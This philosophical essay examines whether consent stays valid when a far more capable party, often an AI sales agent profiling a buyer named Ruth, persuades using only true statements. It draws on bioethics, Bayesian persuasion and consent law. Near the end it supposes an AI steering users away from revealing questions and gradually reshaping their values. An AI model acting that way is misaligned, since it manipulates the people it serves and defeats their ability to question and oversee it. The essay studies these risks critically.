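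A critic can ask why being inside the range should matter so much if position within it does not matter at all. Carter (2021), in *Basic Equality Revisited*, defends range properties by appealing to opacity respect, the idea that respecting people as equals means not acting on assessments of how capable they are beyond the minimum. Others say that differences above the minimum are merely contingent and so cannot affect anyone's status. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, rejects that explanation and appeals instead to a moral attitude that we owe to everyone who has the status.

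Christiano (2014) is less confident that equality is fully preserved, and ends with a dilemma. We could accept that differences in rationality make people unequal in one respect but leave them equal in another. Or we could treat differences above a threshold like differences in natural talent, which give nobody a higher status but do call for some redistribution. The second option seems to suit consent better. Ruth would keep her authority over her money, and the natural thing to redistribute would be capability, perhaps by giving her an adviser as skilled as the seller.

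A sales agent with a profile of Ruth's weak spots acts on a very detailed assessment of her capacities. Whether this disrespects her depends on who owes opacity respect. In Carter (2019), *Opacity Respect, Bureaucracy and Philanthropy*, one version of the account applies only between the state and its citizens, while another also requires individuals to show opacity respect for each other's basic capacities as agents. The wider version faces the objection that it would rule out many ordinary assessments, such as those that teachers, employers and friends make all the time. If a defender could answer that objection, the seller might wrong Ruth by profiling her even when her consent to the sale is valid.

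### A bar that rises with risk

In *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argue for a sliding scale rather than the fixed threshold discussed so far. In a passage that Bromwich and Millum quote, they write, "No single standard for competence is adequate for all decisions." On their view, the more harm a patient can expect from her choice, the more capable she must be, and the surer her doctors must be that she is capable.

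Suppose that a patient with mild dementia has a decision-making ability of 0.6. Taking antibiotics for a urinary infection is low-risk and has a threshold of 0.4, so she can decide for herself. Complex brain surgery is high-risk and has a threshold of 0.7, so someone else must decide. Many clinicians find this sensible because it lets her make choices that carry little risk while protecting her from those that could seriously harm her.

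A problem with the sliding scale is that a decision's risk is different from its difficulty. Bromwich and Millum describe a young woman with a mild cognitive impairment and acute appendicitis. She understands that surgery will save her life and wants it for that reason. Her doctors also offer another X-ray to confirm the diagnosis. Even after lengthy discussion, she cannot follow this choice, which involves a small chance of catching a mistake, a tiny long-term cancer risk and an insurance payment. The sliding scale may count her as competent to decide about the X-ray, which she doesn't understand, but not about the surgery, which she does.

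A defender of the scale could reply that only refusing the surgery is dangerous, so the patient is competent to accept it but not to refuse it. In the bioethicist James Drane's 1985 version of the scale, almost any conscious patient who can express agreement may accept a safe and very beneficial treatment, but only a reflective and self-critical one may refuse it. Bromwich and Millum find this odd, because if only one answer counts, it is hard to see how the patient is deciding anything.

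Ian Wilks defends the asymmetry by analogy with a mediocre tightrope walker, who is competent to cross with a safety net but not without one. The walker's skill is the same in both cases, so Wilks concludes that risk itself affects competence. Schöne-Seifert replies that Wilks has described two different tasks. Crossing with little chance of falling takes great skill, while attempting a crossing where a fall does not matter takes less. She adds that the right comparison is with the decision to go without a net. That decision requires judging one's own skill honestly and understanding what a fall would do, and a poor acrobat may be excellent at both.

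Comparing patients to acrobats also has a more basic problem. Judging a patient incompetent transfers authority over her body to another person, whereas judging someone a bad tightrope walker describes his balance. Because a judgment of incompetence determines who may decide, we cannot work out its standards from how we talk about skills in general.

DeMarco (2002), in *Competence and Paternalism*, disagrees with Buchanan and Brock, with Wilks, and with the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. His objection, which Schöne-Seifert quotes and endorses, is that the sliding scale hides a controversial paternalism inside the concept of competence. A doctor who overrules a patient because her refusal is dangerous should have to defend overruling a competent adult. The sliding scale lets him avoid this by raising the threshold to 0.7 and calling her incompetent. The principle that doctors may not overrule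 competent patients would then be true but empty, because anyone they wanted to overrule would no longer count as competent.

Buchanan and Brock can answer that they never hid the paternalism, since they say that a standard of competence should balance self-determination against well-being. Roberts (2018), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, goes further by proposing that bioethicists replace talk of autonomy with a risk-sensitive account of competence. A person would show her competence by acquiring knowledge, reasoning about means to ends, and forming and revising a life plan, and riskier decisions would demand more of each. This is more informative than a bare number, but the appendicitis case is still a problem for it. Even if these are the right three capacities, we need some reason to demand more of them when a choice is simple but dangerous.

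Feinberg defends the sliding scale on the grounds that we sometimes misjudge who is competent. Mistakes about dangerous choices do more harm, so he argues that we should demand more competence before we let those choices stand. Schöne-Seifert thinks this could be consistent with putting autonomy first if we did not know how much competence people needed, but she replies that in medicine we do know, because ordinary competence is enough. She accepts a more modest precaution, which is to keep the threshold fixed and ask for stronger evidence that a patient meets it when the stakes are high. This seems to capture most of what is attractive about the sliding scale.

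Bromwich and Millum propose another approach, with two thresholds. Someone who can value things has the power to consent. Only someone who can also take responsibility for her decisions, which requires more ability, has a claim that others not interfere with them for her own good. So an eight-year-old can buy a $10.99 toy. If he tries to spend his savings on an $8,000 gaming system, his consent would still waive his right to the money, but the shopkeeper should refuse the sale because she would be taking unfair advantage of him.

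Here is how each rule treats the patient at 0.6, if the two bars in Bromwich and Millum's account are 0.4 and 0.7.

| Rule | Low-risk choice | High-risk choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bar at 0.4 | She decides | She decides |
| Sliding scale | She decides | Someone else decides |
| Fixed bar, stricter evidence | She decides | She decides if her doctors are sure enough that she is above 0.4 |
| Two bars | She decides | She can consent, but others may step in if the choice would harm her |

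The numbers are illustrative, but the last row shows that whether Ruth can give permission is a separate question from whether others may protect her from giving it. A theory can use a different threshold for each.

### Wikler's challenge

On all of these accounts, people above some threshold may make decisions for people below it. In 1979, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitles people of normal intelligence to do this for people with mild intellectual disabilities. If being more intelligent entitles them, it also entitles gifted people to manage the affairs of normal people, which few normal people would accept.

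The obvious solution is to set a threshold. One might argue that normal adults have enough intelligence to run their lives and would gain little from having more, whereas people with mild intellectual disabilities do not have enough. But how much is enough depends on how complicated life is, which is partly up to society. Someone might do well on a small farm but struggle with the leases, credit agreements and insurance policies of a large city. Normal people wrote those documents for people like themselves, so anyone who falls below the threshold can complain that the majority set it.

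In 2009 Wikler returned to the problem in a chapter on whether civil liberties presuppose roughly equal mental ability. He imagined a society in which most people had enhanced their intelligence. Suppose that the threshold for managing one's affairs is 0.4 today and normal adults are at 0.6. If the enhanced majority redesigned banking, law and medicine to suit themselves, the threshold might rise to 1.2. The unenhanced would then be incompetent, even though their abilities hadn't changed. If normal people may now restrict the liberties of those below the threshold for those people's own good, it seems that the enhanced may do the same to the unenhanced.

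The argument also applies when the majority is not human. If AI systems drafted contracts that only other AI systems could understand, ordinary adults could fall below the threshold in the same way.

Classical liberals reply that competent people may restrict incompetent people's liberties for their own good, but that being more capable does not entitle anyone to restrict the liberties of other competent people. Normal adults are competent, so enhanced people have no more authority over them than a chess grandmaster has over her neighbours. This seems right, and it defeats the crude argument that the cleverest should be in charge. But Wikler's challenge is about the threshold of competence itself, and the reply assumes that normal adults would still be above it.

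To complete the reply, a liberal needs a reason for the threshold to stay fixed. Bromwich and Millum's account of the power to consent supplies one, because someone who can direct her life by her own values can still do so when banking becomes incomprehensible. However, their second threshold is harder to keep fixed. If taking responsibility for a mortgage requires understanding it, and nobody unenhanced can understand any mortgage on offer, then others might be permitted to stop an unenhanced adult from signing one. The liberal could insist that this justifies intervening only in mortgages, not in speech, movement or marriage. He could also say that a majority which has made mortgages incomprehensible owes everybody else a simple one. I think both points are plausible, but they limit the consequences of the threshold moving without showing that it could never move.

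Estlund (2019), in *Epistocratic Paternalism*, considers whether those who know best may rule, an arrangement he calls epistocracy. He starts from the premise that knowing better than someone does not usually justify interfering in her choices. His "competence gap proviso" allows exceptions, such as for young children, when the person is below some threshold of competence and interference would do enough to prevent serious mistakes.

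The name is misleading, as Estlund himself warns, because the gap between the parties never justifies interference unless the person is also below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and the interfering party must be better by at least 0.3. An adviser at 3 may not overrule Ruth at 0.6, because she is above the threshold. An adult at 0.9 may overrule a child at 0.2, but a slightly older child at 0.3 may not, because he is only 0.1 better.

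Estlund does not think this settles the political question in favour of democracy. Votes profoundly affect other people, so they are less securely protected than choices about one's own life, and he holds that defenders of democracy must answer the case for epistocracy rather than assume that a right to self-rule defeats it. Ruth's purchase is an easier case because it mostly concerns only her. Estlund's account limits what the enhanced may do to people above the threshold, but the proviso does not specify where the threshold is or who sets it, so Wikler's complaint about its location remains unanswered.

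### Whether greater ability could bring a higher moral status

The liberal reply would also face a problem if enhancement could create beings with a higher moral status than persons. Buchanan, writing alone, denies that it could, because he regards personhood as a threshold. On his view, any being that can reason about what to do, hold others accountable and be held accountable is a person, and doing these things better does not raise its moral status.

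Agar, in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong*, replies that thresholds can be strong or weak. Past a strong threshold, no improvement makes any difference. Past a weak threshold, moderate improvements make no difference but large ones might. A language school uses weak thresholds when it sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Two students in the intermediate class may differ quite a lot in ability, but a student who improves enough moves up. If personhood is a weak threshold, all human beings could be moral equals, as we think they are, and beings far beyond the human range could still have a higher status.

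Buchanan's other main objection is that nobody can say what the higher status would consist in. Agar thinks we should expect this. If the status depends on a cognitive ability we lack, we could not properly understand that ability, because understanding it would mean having it. His positive argument is inductive. We already recognize three levels of status, for rocks, for sentient animals such as sheep, and for persons. Since practical reason can improve without limit, he thinks there are probably further levels above ours.

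This induction is weak because it rests on three cases, and those cases seem to support Buchanan at least as well. Sheep differ from rocks because they can feel, and persons differ from sheep because they can reason about what to do. Each step up brings a new kind of capacity, and nothing in the series suggests that more of the same capacity would be enough. Agar can say that there is some unknown capacity beyond these, but then we have little evidence for estimating how likely that is.

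Agar thinks it would be wrong to create beings of higher moral status than ours, because they might be entitled to use us as we use monkeys in painful experiments to find cures for human diseases. He considers the reply that our capacity for practical reason protects us, and that we would keep this capacity whatever else existed. He thinks it more likely that we are protected because we have the highest status of anyone involved. On that view, we would lose our protection if beings of higher status came to exist, even if we had not changed.

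Even if the seller had a higher moral status, Ruth's consent could still be valid, but her rights would weigh less against the seller's interests. In the extreme case, the seller could permissibly take her £9,000 without asking, so the validity of her consent would no longer matter. The debate over moral status is therefore about how secure Ruth's rights are, not whether she has waived them by consenting.

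### In the person or in the gap

The arguments for a personal threshold mainly concern who gets to decide. They hold that a competent adult should not lose control of her life just because someone else is cleverer. I find them convincing on that point, and they are a strong objection to any version of the gap threshold view that would hand her decisions to another person.

These arguments establish much less about whether a person's decision was voluntary. Suppose the enhanced majority accept the liberal reply and never overrule anyone, but use persuasion instead. A hundred normal adults then make exactly the decisions that the majority would have made for them. Everyone keeps the right to decide, but a right against interference gives no protection here, because nobody has stopped anyone from doing what she chose.

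Competence does not guarantee voluntariness either, since they are separate conditions for valid consent. Rawls observes that adults learn to see things from other people's points of view and to work out what others want and believe, and that they easily do this to a minimum degree. He adds that a manipulator needs the same skills to exploit people. So the seller may be far ahead of Ruth in the very abilities that put her inside the range.

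The usual checks on competence are also a poor defence against persuasion. Doctors presume that an adult is competent until they have a reason for doubt. Schöne-Seifert reports a view that the most prominent reason is the patient's rejection of their recommendation. A patient who agrees rarely prompts the same scrutiny. This works tolerably well when the worry is that the patient cannot reason, but badly when it is that the person recommending the treatment is too good at getting people to agree.

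One response is to count resistance to persuasion as part of competence. Ruth would then be competent to deal with a seller only if *r* ≥ *p* − *m*, where *r* is her ability to resist, *p* is the seller's ability to persuade, and *m* is the largest shortfall we allow. This is like the sliding scale, except that the bar rises with the seller's skill instead of with risk. It avoids the main objection to the sliding scale, which is that danger does not make a choice harder to think through, because a skilled persuader often makes thinking harder.

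However, the condition can be rewritten as *p* − *r* ≤ *m*, so a personal threshold that moves with the other party's ability is equivalent to a fixed limit on the gap. If *m* is 0.2 and Ruth's resistance is 0.6, she is competent to deal with a seller at 0.7 but not with one at 0.9. Wikler's problem also returns, because a sufficiently persuasive seller would make every adult incompetent to deal with it. Another person normally decides for someone who is incompetent, so Ruth would lose authority over her own purchase because of the seller's skill.

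It is better to count the seller's influence against voluntariness. Ruth then keeps the right to decide, and the seller may not take her money until it has stopped controlling her decision. Bromwich and Millum argue similarly about age-of-consent laws that make exceptions for partners close in age. These laws look like they set a threshold based on the age gap, since whether a young teenager's agreement counts depends on how much older the other person is. Bromwich and Millum explain the wrong in the adult's case by grooming, manipulation and harmful exploitation, not by any change in the teenager's competence.

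This leads back to DeGrazia and Millum's two thresholds, one for Ruth's ability and one for the control the seller exerts. Suppose that control above 0.5 makes consent invalid. A system that could exert 0.95 but explains the car plainly and exerts only 0.1 gets valid consent, while an ordinary salesman who exerts 0.6 does not. The size of the capability gap matters only because it limits how much control the seller could exert.

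A defender of the gap threshold can borrow Agar's point about weak thresholds. Perhaps differences in persuasive skill within the human range do not matter by themselves, just as differences within the intermediate Spanish class do not, but far larger differences do. Our confidence that competent adults can look after themselves comes almost entirely from their dealings with other humans. Those dealings are good evidence of how Ruth would fare with an experienced salesman, but much weaker evidence of how she would fare with a system that foresees nearly everything she will do. The defender would still need to show that such a system could not deal with Ruth without controlling what she decides. If it gave her the facts she asked for and then left her alone for a week, it might not control her decision.

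## Whether true statements alone can manufacture agreement

One simple rule would let a seller tell Ruth anything true. This rule is easier to write and enforce than a ban on undue influence. If it were enough to protect her consent, the capability gap would matter much less, because even the most persuasive system could only tell her true things about a car.

### Giving reasons as a form of respect

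The case for the rule rests on a distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion as providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It defines manipulation as exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage a person's decision-making. The paper also reports a standard view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible, because it appeals to a person's capacity for reason and so respects her as an agent. *The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley, 2026) starts from the similar premise that, on moral questions, offering people reasons is an essential way of recognizing their rational agency.

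A listener who is given a reason also decides for herself whether it matters. When the salesman mentions that the car has done only 20,000 miles, Ruth decides whether she cares about low mileage. A surgeon who explains the risks unusually clearly seems, if anything, to improve her patient's consent. If persuasive skill were only the ability to find and explain relevant truths, consent might become more valid as the gap in capability widened.

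But persuasive skill includes other things. El-Sayed and colleagues admitted that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach explains the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. The shaming could consist entirely of true remarks, so a ban on false statements would still allow persuasion that isn't rational.

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, set a stricter standard for rational persuasion. In the cases they regard as uncontroversial, the speaker changes the listener's mind only by explicitly stating facts that support the conclusion. The listener changes her mind because she recognizes those facts as reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. Threats, bribes and subliminal images don't meet this standard. Mitchell and Douglas argue that a speaker can meet it and still wrong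 the listener.

### What a truthful speaker still controls

In one of their cases, Daphne has just walked past a shop and knows that it is shut, but she wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time of day, that the hours on the sign in the window include the present time, and that today is a weekday. All of this is true, and Charles reasonably treats it as evidence that the shop is open. A ban on deception would rule out what Daphne does, but a ban on lying would not. DeGrazia and Millum's duty to disclose would also rule it out, since she knows the one fact that would change his plans.

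It is harder to say what goes wrong when the listener acquires no false belief about the facts. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes a doctor whose ninety-year-old patient wants an expensive treatment that he has already decided not to give her. He truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Because the patient values any chance of better health, Gorin thinks the doctor manipulated her by choosing the wording that would put her off.

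Gorin also argues that people can manipulate one another with sound arguments. Suppose someone plans to tell a friend an outrageous lie in two months, and prepares by giving him only sensible advice and accurate information until then. The would-be liar has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks that if the friend discovered the plan, he could still reasonably judge that he had been manipulated, even though he had received only good guidance. A manipulator cares only whether a reason works, and good reasons sometimes work better than bad ones.

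This kind of manipulation doesn't necessarily invalidate consent. A sales agent might spend months giving Ruth honest advice about tyres and insurance so that she will trust it when it offers her a car. If the car is as good as the agent says and she knows everything relevant about it, her complaint is more about the agent's motives than her own decision. Gorin himself denies that manipulation is always wrong. The doctor's wording is more damaging to consent, because it changed the patient's answer without giving her any information that the other wording lacked.

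A speaker also chooses which truths each listener hears. Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines Peter, a politician who uses only honest, evidence-based arguments but shows each voter just the ones most likely to win them over. Mitchell appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. If a driver asks the way to the station and hears only that it is at the end of the next road, he will assume he can drive down that road. A speaker who knows that it is a one-way street he cannot enter from this end has misled him. Peter's voters similarly assume he has told them what he stands for. He cannot plead lack of time, because he repeatedly sends each voter the same few arguments when he could have sent the others.

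Whether an omission misleads depends on what the listener expects. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers people who argue for a conclusion they believe but leave out a fact because they fear the listener would count it as evidence against that conclusion. Breakey thinks this usually wrongs the listener, who never agreed to let someone else filter his evidence. It also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it works only if the listener does not know about it, and burying the fact in fine print is no better.

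Breakey makes exceptions for speakers who run out of time and for listeners who have a compelling reason to expect one-sided arguments. Ruth expects such arguments from a car salesman, so she can discount what he says and look elsewhere for what he leaves out. She might not expect them from an AI system that she treats as her adviser, and the same omissions would then mislead her.

### True reasons at the wrong moment

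Even complete and balanced information can come too early. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it comes from distrust of her ability to weigh them herself and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make. Mitchell and Douglas illustrate this with Bertha, who has just learned she is pregnant and has time to decide whether to continue the pregnancy. An acquaintance immediately gives her good but unrequested reasons for one option. Bertha can ignore them, but they make it harder for her to think the question through in her own way, and she may realize too late that she would have chosen differently. For similar reasons, a philosophy teacher might keep her opinion to herself until her students have thought about a problem.

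In a later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, Tsai argues that interference that would be wrong from a stranger may be acceptable from a friend. Friends share a history, know each other, and are vulnerable to each other. A system with a detailed profile of Ruth might know her as well as her sister does, but she knows little about it and it has trusted her with nothing. So on Tsai's account, knowing her well does not by itself entitle the system to intervene as a friend might.

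Other philosophers accept that rational persuasion can be disrespectful but disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. That would explain why Bertha could make the advice unobjectionable by asking for it. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve it.

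These accounts explain how giving a person true reasons can wrong her, but they offer little support for thinking that her later consent is invalid. Bertha still understands her options, and nobody has removed any of them. The worry about validity is stronger when the speaker doesn't care about the listener's good. A seller that can predict when Ruth will be tired or about to compare prices can give her true reasons when she is least likely to look for others.

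### How far the truth can steer an ideal listener

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that selecting which true information someone receives can steer them even if they reason perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor and a judge both think there is a 30% chance that a defendant is guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person exactly as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the chance of guilt is at least 50%. (At exactly 50% she has no preference, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts.) The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but he must report the results honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

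Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an implicated defendant has a 30 in 60, or 50%, chance of being guilty, so she convicts. She acquits the other 40 defendants, who are certainly innocent.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
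|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals everything | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Prosecutor's best design | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 people although she knows that only 30 of them are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions. She is still right 70% of the time, just as she would be with no investigation, but she now convicts 30 innocent people, whereas without it she would have acquitted 30 guilty ones. This is terrible for the innocent defendants, but by her own standards she is no worse off. An ideal reasoner can never expect to do worse by receiving true information, because she could always ignore it.

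The example also shows a limit on how far true statements can persuade. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on new evidence, requires the judge's beliefs after the investigation to average out at the belief she started with. Here, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If she starts at *p* and convicts at *t*, the prosecutor can secure convictions in at most *p*/*t* of cases, which is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he could not gain more from any other form of communication. His intelligence does not appear in the formula, so against an ideal listener, a superhuman prosecutor could do no better than a human one who had worked out the best design.

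Predicting the listener still helps the speaker reach that limit. A judge who required a 90% chance of guilt would convict at most a third of the defendants. In a paper on judges who dread wrongful convictions, Robertson finds that the prosecutor benefits even when this dread is extreme, provided he does not underestimate it. If he designed his investigation for a judge who convicts at a 50% chance of guilt, but she required 60%, she would acquit everyone.

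Ruth's consent would probably be valid in a case like the prosecutor's. Suppose a car has a 30% chance of suiting her, she will buy it if that chance reaches 50%, and the seller openly commissions an inspection designed in the same way. She knows how the inspection works, and the seller has nothing left to disclose because it knows no more about the car than she does. The seller has steered her without exploiting any mistake of hers.

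### Where a real buyer differs from the judge

Little (2023), a survey of formal models of persuasion, covers only listeners who understand the speaker's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A person facing a speaker who reasons far better may not know how that speaker selected the evidence.

Suppose a car that suits Ruth has 16 attractive features out of 20, while an unsuitable car has 8. She starts out 30% confident that the car suits her. If she learns that three features picked at random are all attractive, she should become about 81% confident, because that result is ten times as likely with a suitable car. But a seller who chooses which features to mention can find three attractive ones in either kind of car, so hearing about them should leave her at 30%.

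If the buyer mistakes the seller's selection for a random sample, she will buy whatever he offers. Of 100 such buyers, all buy and 70 end up with an unsuitable car. The 60% limit no longer holds, although the seller has said nothing false.

The ideal listener also has unlimited attention. If Ruth has time to take in only three of the 20 features, a seller who discloses them all can still choose which three she notices by putting them first. Full disclosure then protects her no better than selective disclosure. A more capable speaker can also produce far more true material than she could read. This is a serious advantage, given the experimental finding that AI systems persuade through the volume of their claims.

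Finally, Kamenica and Gentzkow do not allow the speaker to change what the listener wants. Their judge always thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one. Suppose the prosecutor told the judge true and moving stories about the victims of people whom courts had wrongly acquitted, until she thought acquitting the guilty was two and a half times as bad as convicting the innocent. She would then convict whenever the chance of guilt was above about 29%, so she would convict all 100 defendants without any investigation. She would be right only 30 times by her old standards, but would be doing the best she could by her new ones with the information she had.

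### Whether suspicion can force the facts out

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately reached a more hopeful result about speakers who must tell the truth but may leave things out. Under the right conditions, a sceptical listener can force such a speaker to reveal everything.

Suppose used cars are worth £5,000, £6,000, £7,000, £8,000 or £9,000, in equal numbers. Each seller knows what his car is worth and can either prove it or stay silent. If buyers paid the average of £7,000 for any car whose seller stayed silent, owners of cars worth £8,000 or £9,000 would prove their cars' worth. Buyers would then realize that silent sellers had cars worth £7,000 or less, and would offer only £6,000, the average of the remaining cars. Owners of £7,000 cars would then do better to prove their cars' worth, followed by owners of £6,000 cars. Eventually buyers would treat silence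 as a sign of the worst car, and no seller would gain by staying silent.

The same reasoning protects the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their results hold even if the prosecutor can conceal what he finds, as long as the judge knows which investigation he carried out and can verify whatever he reveals.

These conditions are demanding. Buyers must know that the seller has the information, which way he would like to mislead them, and that any proof he offers is genuine. If half of all sellers did not know what their cars were worth, the owner of a bad car could stay silent and pass for one of them. A large predictive asymmetry makes the conditions even harder to meet. Ruth cannot be suspicious of the seller's silence about the size of the boot if she has never wondered whether her mother's wheelchair would fit.

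Ruth could get round this without first thinking of the wheelchair by asking a general question, such as "Do you know anything that you expect would change my mind?" A seller who had to answer truthfully would have to say yes, and a refusal to answer would be a warning. But she would still need to think of asking, have some way of telling whether the answer was true, and cope with an answer that might contain hundreds of items.

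### Goals that conversation can change

Such a question helps Ruth less if the conversation has changed what she wants. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, argues that human goals are underdetermined and open to influence. He finds no principled line between counsel, which changes people's goals in a good way, and manipulation, which changes them in a bad way. Even straightforward, true statements can change what a person is trying to do.

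According to Byrnes, people make this distinction by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to come from Bob's will, not Ahmed's. Byrnes thinks this wrongly treats a person's will as uncaused. Ruth's deepest wishes depend on her biology, her circumstances and what people have said to her. Byrnes argues that the better a system can model someone, the less sense it makes to ask whether that person's choice is truly their own.

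This seems too strong as a claim about consent, because Ruth's sister can predict Ruth's choices too. But Byrnes is right that prediction and influence are hard to separate once the speaker can foresee how every sentence will affect what the listener wants.

Byrnes also considers several ways to define manipulation. One is to compare what a person wants after a conversation with an AI to what she would have wanted if the AI had done nothing, but then even a useful history lesson might count as manipulation. Another standard is what she would conclude after unlimited reflection, though Byrnes doubts that such reflection has a well-defined result. He finds it more intuitive that an AI should provide information without having a preference about what the listener ends up wanting. He rejects this too, because he thinks that an AI cannot explain a new and difficult idea without caring whether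 the listener understands it, and that what people believe affects what they desire.

That objection is weaker when the AI is only asking for consent. An adviser could try hard to make Ruth understand a car without caring whether she buys it, but a seller wants her to buy it.

In the comments on Byrnes's essay, one reader defines manipulation without mentioning free will. On this definition, an AI manipulates a person if it uses falsehoods or partial truths to give her mistaken beliefs, and she then acts on them in a way that furthers its preferences. This covers Daphne and the closed shop, but not the judge whose standards changed, since she had no mistaken belief. Another reader points out that some influence is clearly manipulative and some clearly isn't, and that people can consent to influence in advance, as they do when they hire a coach or therapist. A third replies that quite a few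 clients later decide that their coach or therapist manipulated them.

Still, clear cases may be enough for many questions about consent. Byrnes wants a definition precise enough to build into the motives of a very powerful AI, but a court can condemn obvious manipulation without knowing exactly where manipulation begins. Byrnes also usefully suggests that people should judge an influence beforehand, because someone who had been brainwashed would be glad of it afterwards. For Ruth, this test means asking whether she would have agreed last month to the conversations that made her want this car.

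### An AI that may neither lie nor omit

A designer could forbid an AI to threaten people, get them addicted, lie to them or leave out anything about its plans. The AI would still choose how to explain those plans. It could introduce an alien idea through a familiar analogy, then proceed in steps so small that nobody objected to any one. People might end up approving something that would have horrified them at the start. But their horror might have been prejudice, so the change of mind alone does not show that anything went wrong.

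A more revealing test is whether their approval depends on the plan's merits. If an AI that obeyed all these rules could get people to approve any plan, their approval would be no evidence that a plan was good. The limit that Bayes' rule imposes makes this impossible with an ideal listener, but it might be possible with human beings. People regard a quiet twenty-minute conversation as harmless and weeks of sleep deprivation as brainwashing, partly because no human can remake someone's values in twenty minutes. If an AI could, a rule that permitted conversation would no longer prevent the effects of brainwashing.

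Readers of Byrnes's essay disagree about whether questioning an AI would help prevent manipulation. One proposes telling an obedient AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. If the AI likes pink ponies and admits that it keeps making futures full of them sound attractive, the user can tell it to stop. If she doesn't, and it eventually convinces her, she may simply like ponies. Another reader replies that the AI could steer her away from asking the revealing question, or make commitments in advance so that the honest answer sounded less alarming.

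This reply seems right about a user whose only source of information is the AI. Truthfulness therefore protects consent only partly, and most of that protection depends on how well the listener can check and question what she hears. A ban on lying rules out the crudest methods and makes every answer more useful to someone who knows what to ask. But the 70 buyers with unsuitable cars heard only true statements. They could have avoided the mistake by showing the car to an independent mechanic who could point out its unattractive features.

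A mechanic cannot tell Ruth whether she wanted a sports car before the sales agent began talking about them. It would help more if she had written down what she needed a car for before she first spoke to the agent. If her wishes no longer matched what she wrote, she could ask what had changed her mind.

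## Legal rules that disregard consent between unequal parties

Ruth can write down what she wants before she meets a seller, but lawmakers do not always rely on people to take such precautions. In some unequal relationships, the law says the weaker party's agreement does not count, or is not enough, however willingly she gave it. These rules resemble a gap threshold, although they mostly concern gaps in age, authority and dependence, not in skill at persuasion.

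### Four rules for unequal parties

Age-of-consent laws are the most familiar example. Under section 150.1 of Canada's *Criminal Code*, an adult who has sexual contact with someone under 16 generally cannot use the younger person's consent as a defence. Close-in-age exceptions allow the accused to rely on the consent of a 12- or 13-year-old if the accused is less than two years older, and on that of a 14- or 15-year-old if less than five years older. Neither exception applies if the accused is in a position of trust or authority over the younger person, if the younger person depends on the accused, or if the relationship is exploitative.

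A 15-year-old's consent can give a defence to an 18-year-old but not to a 22-year-old. Once the younger person turns 16, the age gap stops mattering for these offences. The law therefore limits the age gap only when the younger person is below a set age, much like Estlund's competence gap proviso.

Canada has raised its age of consent more than once. A history published by the Government of Canada puts it at 12 for girls until 1890 and at 14 after that. It was still 14 in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2005), and Parliament raised it to 16 in 2008. Parliament did so because it had changed its mind about how much protection 15-year-olds should have, not because they had become less competent.

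American federal law protects adults in custody regardless of their ability. Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a federal prison guard who has sex with a detainee under his authority can go to prison for up to 15 years. In 2022 Congress created a similar offence for federal law enforcement officers who have sex with anyone under arrest or in federal custody. Neither offence mentions consent. The only defence listed alongside them, a reasonable mistake about age, applies to a separate offence against minors. The guard's authority over the detainee is enough to make him guilty, even if she is cleverer and more persuasive than he is.

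Prisoners can consent to take part in research, but their consent is not sufficient. The US Department of Health and Human Services restricts such research because imprisonment could prevent "a truly voluntary and uncoerced decision". With a few exemptions, researchers funded by the department may involve prisoners only in studies of crime and imprisonment, prisons as institutions, conditions that particularly affect prisoners (such as hepatitis), or treatments likely to benefit the participants.

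A review board that includes a prisoner or a prisoners' representative must approve each study involving prisoners. The board has to find that volunteers outside prison would accept the same risks and that parole boards will ignore who took part. It must also find that the benefits are not so large, compared with ordinary prison life, that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks, as better food might for someone who has eaten badly for years. Training slides from JCOIN (2024), an American research network on opioid addiction and criminal justice, give another reason for the rules, one that would apply even if every prisoner's consent were valid: prisoners should have a fair share of both the burdens and the benefits of research.

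The remaining rule comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires consent to the use of personal data to be freely given. Under Recital 43, which is explanatory and not binding on its own, a person's consent should not count as a valid legal ground for using her data if there is a clear imbalance between her and the organization that wants it, especially if that organization is a public authority.

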